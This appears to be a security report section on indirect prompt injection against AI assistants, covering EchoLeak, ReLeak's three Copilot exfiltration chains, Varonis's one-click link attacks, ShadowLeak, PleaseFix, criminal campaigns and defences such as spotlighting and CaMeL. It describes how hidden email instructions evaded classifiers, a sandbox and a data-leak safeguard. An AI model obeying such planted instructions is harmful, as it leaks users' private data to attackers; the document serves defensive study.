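Willison explains these cases with what he calls the "lethal trifecta". An AI system is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Copilot had access to the employee's mail and files, anyone could send the employee an email, and the chat page loaded images through Teams. On this view, the particular mistakes in the link filter and the CSP matter less, because an attacker who loses one way to send data out can look for another. Willison therefore recommends removing one of the three elements altogether. The ability to send data out is usually the easiest to remove, since an assistant that can't see private data or outside content is much less useful.

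A later attack on Salesforce's assistant, Agentforce, fits the same description. In September 2025 researchers at Noma Security showed that someone could submit hostile instructions through a sales enquiry form. When an employee asked about the enquiry, Agentforce leaked customers' email addresses through an image. Salesforce had a CSP to prevent this, but it still allowed a domain whose registration had expired, and the researchers registered that domain themselves.

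Aim proposed a different term, "LLM scope violation", for untrusted content that makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. Ravia accepts that EchoLeak is indirect prompt injection but argues that defenders need narrower categories. His example is the stack overflow, a memory error in which data spills over in one part of a program's memory. Once programmers had identified it as a distinct problem, they could develop a specific defence, the stack canary. The program places a known value beside its data, checks it later, and stops if an overflow has changed it.

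EchoLeak's email might have looked like an ordinary message to a colleague, but it referred to information outside the email. Ravia considers this the clearest warning sign in the attack. A filter could check for it without deciding whether the email was addressed to a person or a machine. Aim says it has built such a protection, so it also has a commercial reason to promote the category.

Willison argues that the underlying problem has always been that a language model cannot take into account where each part of its input came from, and he sees no new pattern that needs a name. He compares the problem to SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs a stranger's text as a command.

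Willison is right about the cause, and a scope violation is one of its effects. Naming an effect can still be useful if it leads to a working defence, as it did with the stack overflow. But a program can check exactly whether a canary has changed, while what counts as a scope violation depends on what the user agreed to. An employee may well want Copilot to compare a supplier's email with an internal contract, and a filter would have to infer from the employee's question whether Copilot may use the contract when it processes the email.

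Willison doubts that filters can be reliable enough. Companies often advertise products that catch 95% of attacks, but he calls that a failing grade in web security because attackers can keep trying until something gets through. In August 2026 he discussed some evidence against this view, from tests of an automatic safety check in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, tried indirect prompt injection 720 times against three of Anthropic's models with the check on, and no attempt succeeded. Willison wrote that he would love to believe the problem was solved, but he asked for more independent confirmation and described an attack, using a malicious software package, that he did not think the check could stop.

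## ReLeak: the same result in Copilot a year later

Aim's research team kept testing Copilot after EchoLeak. Cato Networks, a network security company, bought Aim in September 2025, and the team became Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026, the team disclosed three more zero-click exploit chains against Microsoft 365 Copilot in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026). Microsoft had already patched all three, and Cato knew of no victims.

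The three chains begin as EchoLeak did, with an unopened email whose hidden instructions Copilot follows when the employee asks an ordinary work question. Copilot could use any data the employee had permission to see. Microsoft's XPIA classifier stopped none of the chains. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, Copilot did not follow direct orders in an email but could be made to follow instructions that looked like legitimate requests. EchoLeak had got past the same classifier in much the same way.

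### Three ways out

The chains differ in how the data leaves. In one, Copilot put confidential information into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser automatically loaded the image through Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and Bing's server passed the information to the attacker's server. EchoLeak had used a Teams service for this.

Another chain used Copilot's ability to create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. The instructions made Copilot save a file containing a link whose address included the confidential data. Microsoft's background software then processed the file and followed the link. Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026) reports that in Cato's tests the data arrived one to eight minutes after the chat ended, without anyone opening the file. The data did not pass through the employee's browser, so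 the chat page's CSP could not have blocked the leak.

The last chain used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs Python programs in a sandbox. Microsoft guarantees in its documentation that no network traffic can enter or leave this sandbox, but the researchers bypassed the restriction and sent data directly to an outside server. An attacker on a phone usually has to corrupt memory before running any code, whereas Copilot runs code as a normal feature, so containing that code depended entirely on the sandbox. Companies can also add the code interpreter to assistants they build with Microsoft's tools, though Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, notes that nobody has confirmed whether the flaw affected those assistants.

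Microsoft rated the code interpreter flaw Critical on its own scale. Its CVSS score is 8.6, revised up from 7.4. For a flaw whose only effect is to expose confidential data beyond the vulnerable component, the CVSS formula gives 7.4 if the attack requires user interaction and 8.6 if it does not. The revision may therefore reflect a decision that the employee's question doesn't count as user interaction, though other combinations of ratings can also produce a 7.4.

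### How much had improved?

Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft patched the code interpreter on 17 September, the file flaw on 11 November and the Bing flaw on 15 November, all on its own servers. The code interpreter fix took seven weeks at most, and the other two took between 12 and 16 weeks. Microsoft was somewhat faster than it had been with EchoLeak, which took about five months to fix.

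Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, quotes the Cato researchers' verdict that "too little progress has been made". Cato sells security products for AI systems, so it has a reason to stress the danger. But its main point is hard to dispute: more than a year after the EchoLeak disclosure, a stranger's email could still direct Copilot to collect private data and send it out.

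Finding such flaws may also be getting easier. Cato's researchers supervised AI agents that wrote test cases, analyzed Copilot's refusals and adjusted their next attempts. Attackers could use the same method to search for gaps in a filter.

### Three one-click attacks on Copilot

The company Varonis disclosed three one-click attacks on Copilot in 2026. Reprompt and CoSnitch affected the consumer version, while SearchLeak affected the search feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot.

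| Attack | Disclosed | Victim's action | Exit route | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reprompt | January 2026 | Click a link | Copilot's own web fetching | January 2026, after a report in August 2025 |
| SearchLeak | June 2026 | Click a link | Image address routed through Bing | By June 2026, on Microsoft's servers |
| CoSnitch | August 2026 | Click a link | Copilot's own web fetching | 18 August 2026, after a report in December 2025 |

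Each link led to a real Microsoft address, so a filter that checks a site's reputation would have let it through. The attacker put instructions in the part of the address meant for the user's question, and Copilot treated them as if the user had typed them.

Reprompt then had to get past a safeguard against leaking personal data in web requests, but Varonis found that the safeguard covered only the initial request. In one test, Copilot removed a secret phrase from its first request but included the phrase when it repeated the request. The attacker's server could also answer each request with further instructions, and the theft continued after the victim closed the Copilot tab.

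SearchLeak exploited the fact that Copilot made dangerous formatting harmless only after an answer was complete. Taler (2026), in *SearchLeak*, explains that the browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the attacker's image by then. The request went to Bing's image search, which the CSP allowed, and Bing fetched the outside address. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* gives the flaw a CVSS score of 6.5 and attributes that medium rating to the need for a click. Microsoft, however, rated it critical on its own scale.

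A link could normally fill in Copilot's question box but not submit the question. For *CoSnitch* (2026), Varonis researchers repeatedly asked Copilot why, and one of its explanations included an undocumented setting that let a link submit the question. *CoSnitch* shows that the injected question could then search a connected Gmail account, for example for passwords, and send the results out when Copilot fetched a web page.

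CoSnitch also included a way to plant instructions in Copilot's memory, which carries over from one conversation to the next. Changing a password did not remove them; the user had to find and delete the memory entry. According to Varonis, the one-click link could plant such instructions, but the researchers demonstrated a different method, in which the user asked Copilot to summarise a web page that the attacker had prepared.

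The clearest recurring weakness is that trusted Microsoft servers will contact an outside address on request. EchoLeak used Teams in 2025, and SearchLeak and later ReLeak used Bing. Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak by June 2026, but attackers could still get data out through Bing, by a route that Cato reported no earlier than 29 July. Microsoft may have closed one route through Bing and missed another, or it may have fixed a different part of the SearchLeak chain.

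Reprompt and CoSnitch both used Copilot's web fetching, but that is weaker evidence of a failed repair because Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, before Microsoft had patched Reprompt.

### Zero-click attacks on other assistants

Other companies' assistants had similar problems. In September 2025 the security company Radware disclosed ShadowLeak, an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that investigates a subject over many steps and writes a report. The attack worked only if the victim had connected a Gmail account and asked Deep Research to go through the emails in it. Hidden instructions in one email made Deep Research collect personal details from other emails and open a web address that contained those details.

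That request came from OpenAI's servers, not from the victim's browser, so the attack did not need an image in the answer, and a company monitoring its own network would not have seen the data leave. OpenAI fixed the flaw before Radware published its findings.

If an assistant can act on websites, an attacker can use it to do more than steal data. At the Black Hat security conference in 2026, Zenity Labs presented PleaseFix, a group of attacks on browser agents, which operate a web browser on the user's behalf. Antipov (2026) reports in *Письмо в ящике, хаос в браузере* that the user only had to ask the agent to sort through the mailbox. Instructions hidden in an email could then make the agent read private files, send data to the attacker or take over accounts.

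ReLeak, ShadowLeak and PleaseFix all required the user to ask for something, though an ordinary request was enough. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns that an attack may be possible even without direct input from the user.

### Are criminals using these attacks?

Criminals were trying indirect prompt injection in 2026, but there is much better evidence of attempts than of successful thefts. The broadest survey comes from Google, which searched a public web archive of 2 to 3 billion pages a month. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Other injections were pranks, such as telling an AI agent to write like a bird.

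Real prompt injections are difficult to count. Google found that most of the text its early scans flagged was harmless, often because it came from research papers and articles about prompt injection. Few of the real injections tried to steal data. Google's researchers, quoted by Slashdot, said they had not seen significant numbers of advanced attacks, such as those using data theft methods that security researchers published in 2025.

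The scan covered public web pages but not social media, and it could not have found an attack like EchoLeak or ReLeak, which arrives in a private mailbox.

Another company, Forcepoint, found web pages with complete instructions for making a PayPal payment, written for AI agents that can spend money. Its researchers suspected that someone was using organised tools, because several sites shared the same templates. In July 2026 the security company Zscaler described two campaigns. One used fake software documentation to tell AI coding agents that they needed to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. The other promoted an imitation of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings.

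Zscaler tested both campaigns on its own agent, running it with 26 models. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that four of the models made the fraudulent payment. Two models mistook the fake DeBank site for the real one, but none did when the agent had the real site for comparison. These results show that the payment scam could work on some agents, but they don't show that anyone lost money to it.

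Criminals can also buy tools for such attacks. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the email security company Proofpoint found sellers offering tools that create malicious emails and PDFs, with prices starting at about $150 a month. Proofpoint had not established that criminals were using these methods widely, and several were still experimental.

None of these reports identifies a person or company that lost data or money, but there could still have been victims. Citizen Lab could confirm Pegasus infections from traces on people's phones. For a victim of ReLeak's file chain, the only visible sign might have been an unfamiliar document.

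### Filtering what the model reads

Some defences against indirect prompt injection try to stop hostile instructions before the model follows them. Microsoft described its approach in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, published in July 2025, a few weeks after the EchoLeak disclosure. It uses a classifier and a method called spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can recognise it. One version replaces every space in an email with a special character. The model should then treat that text as material to read, not as instructions.

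Spotlighting did well at first against attacks that were not designed to defeat it. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines and colleagues at Microsoft, 2024) reported that it reduced the success rate of test attacks from more than 50% to below 2%. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences, including spotlighting, with attacks adapted to each one. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although success rates in the original tests of most were reported as close to zero.

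Willison's objection that attackers can keep trying applies even to a filter that catches 99% of attacks. If each hostile email has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker who learns from each failure should do better.

A stricter filter will also block more legitimate messages, such as a security team's own emails about prompt injection. Filters are still worth having because they stop crude attacks and force attackers to do more work. Gavish, who works on AI security at Google, writes that indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you “solve” and move on".

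### Closing the exits

Another approach accepts that some instructions will get through and tries to prevent them from doing harm. Microsoft says this is part of its strategy. It blocks known ways of sending data out, such as images in answers, with fixed rules that do not depend on the model's judgement. This principle is sound because an attacker can't get around a fixed rule by manipulating the model, but ReLeak succeeded because the rules did not cover every way of sending data out.

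Taler recommends checking a CSP for any permitted domain that will fetch an address supplied by someone else, and making an answer safe before the browser displays any of it. The first measure applies to EchoLeak's Teams route as well as to SearchLeak. Neither measure would have stopped ReLeak's file chain or code chain, which did not use the browser to send data.

Copilot had those two exits only because it could create files and run code. Every new ability of this kind gives developers another exit to find and close, but removing the ability makes the assistant less useful. For instance, an assistant that can't contact outside servers can't read a web page for its user.

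Developers can instead require the user's approval before the assistant sends anything. An attack would no longer be zero-click, but people who see frequent requests may approve them without reading. Blocking the routes by which data can leave also does little against an attack that causes harm inside the user's accounts, such as one that makes a browser agent buy something.

### Limiting what untrusted text can control

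A more ambitious approach is to design the assistant so that an email can supply information but not control what the assistant does. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich built such a system, CaMeL, and described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. In CaMeL, one model sees this request but not the meeting notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, extracts Bob's address and the document's name, fetches the document and sends it. A separate model reads the notes and supplies the address and name, but it cannot use any tools. A malicious instruction in the notes therefore cannot add a step to the program.

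It could still change a detail, such as by replacing Bob's address with the attacker's. To prevent this, the software that runs the program records where each piece of data came from and who is allowed to see it. Before sending the document, the software checks these records against a set of rules. If the recipient is not allowed to see the document, it stops or asks the employee. This check is ordinary code, so no wording in the notes can override it.

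The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for assistants that handle things like email, bank accounts and travel bookings. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, while an undefended system completed 84%. CaMeL also needed nearly three times as much input and output text, which makes it slower and more expensive.

The design doesn't suit some tasks, such as when an employee asks the assistant to do whatever a colleague's email requests, because the program can't be completed until a model has read the email. Someone has to write the rules about who may see what, and if those rules are too strict, the employee will constantly have to approve actions. CaMeL also cannot guarantee that a summary is true, because a hostile email can still mislead the model that reads it.

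A design like this would probably have stopped two of the ReLeak chains. Answering a question about a project milestone doesn't require saving a file or running code, so the program would contain neither step. The Bing chain is harder to prevent because the model that reads the email could still put the stolen data in an image address in its answer, and the browser would load that address when it displayed the answer. The designers would have to treat displaying an image as a way of sending data and check it as they would an email to Bob.
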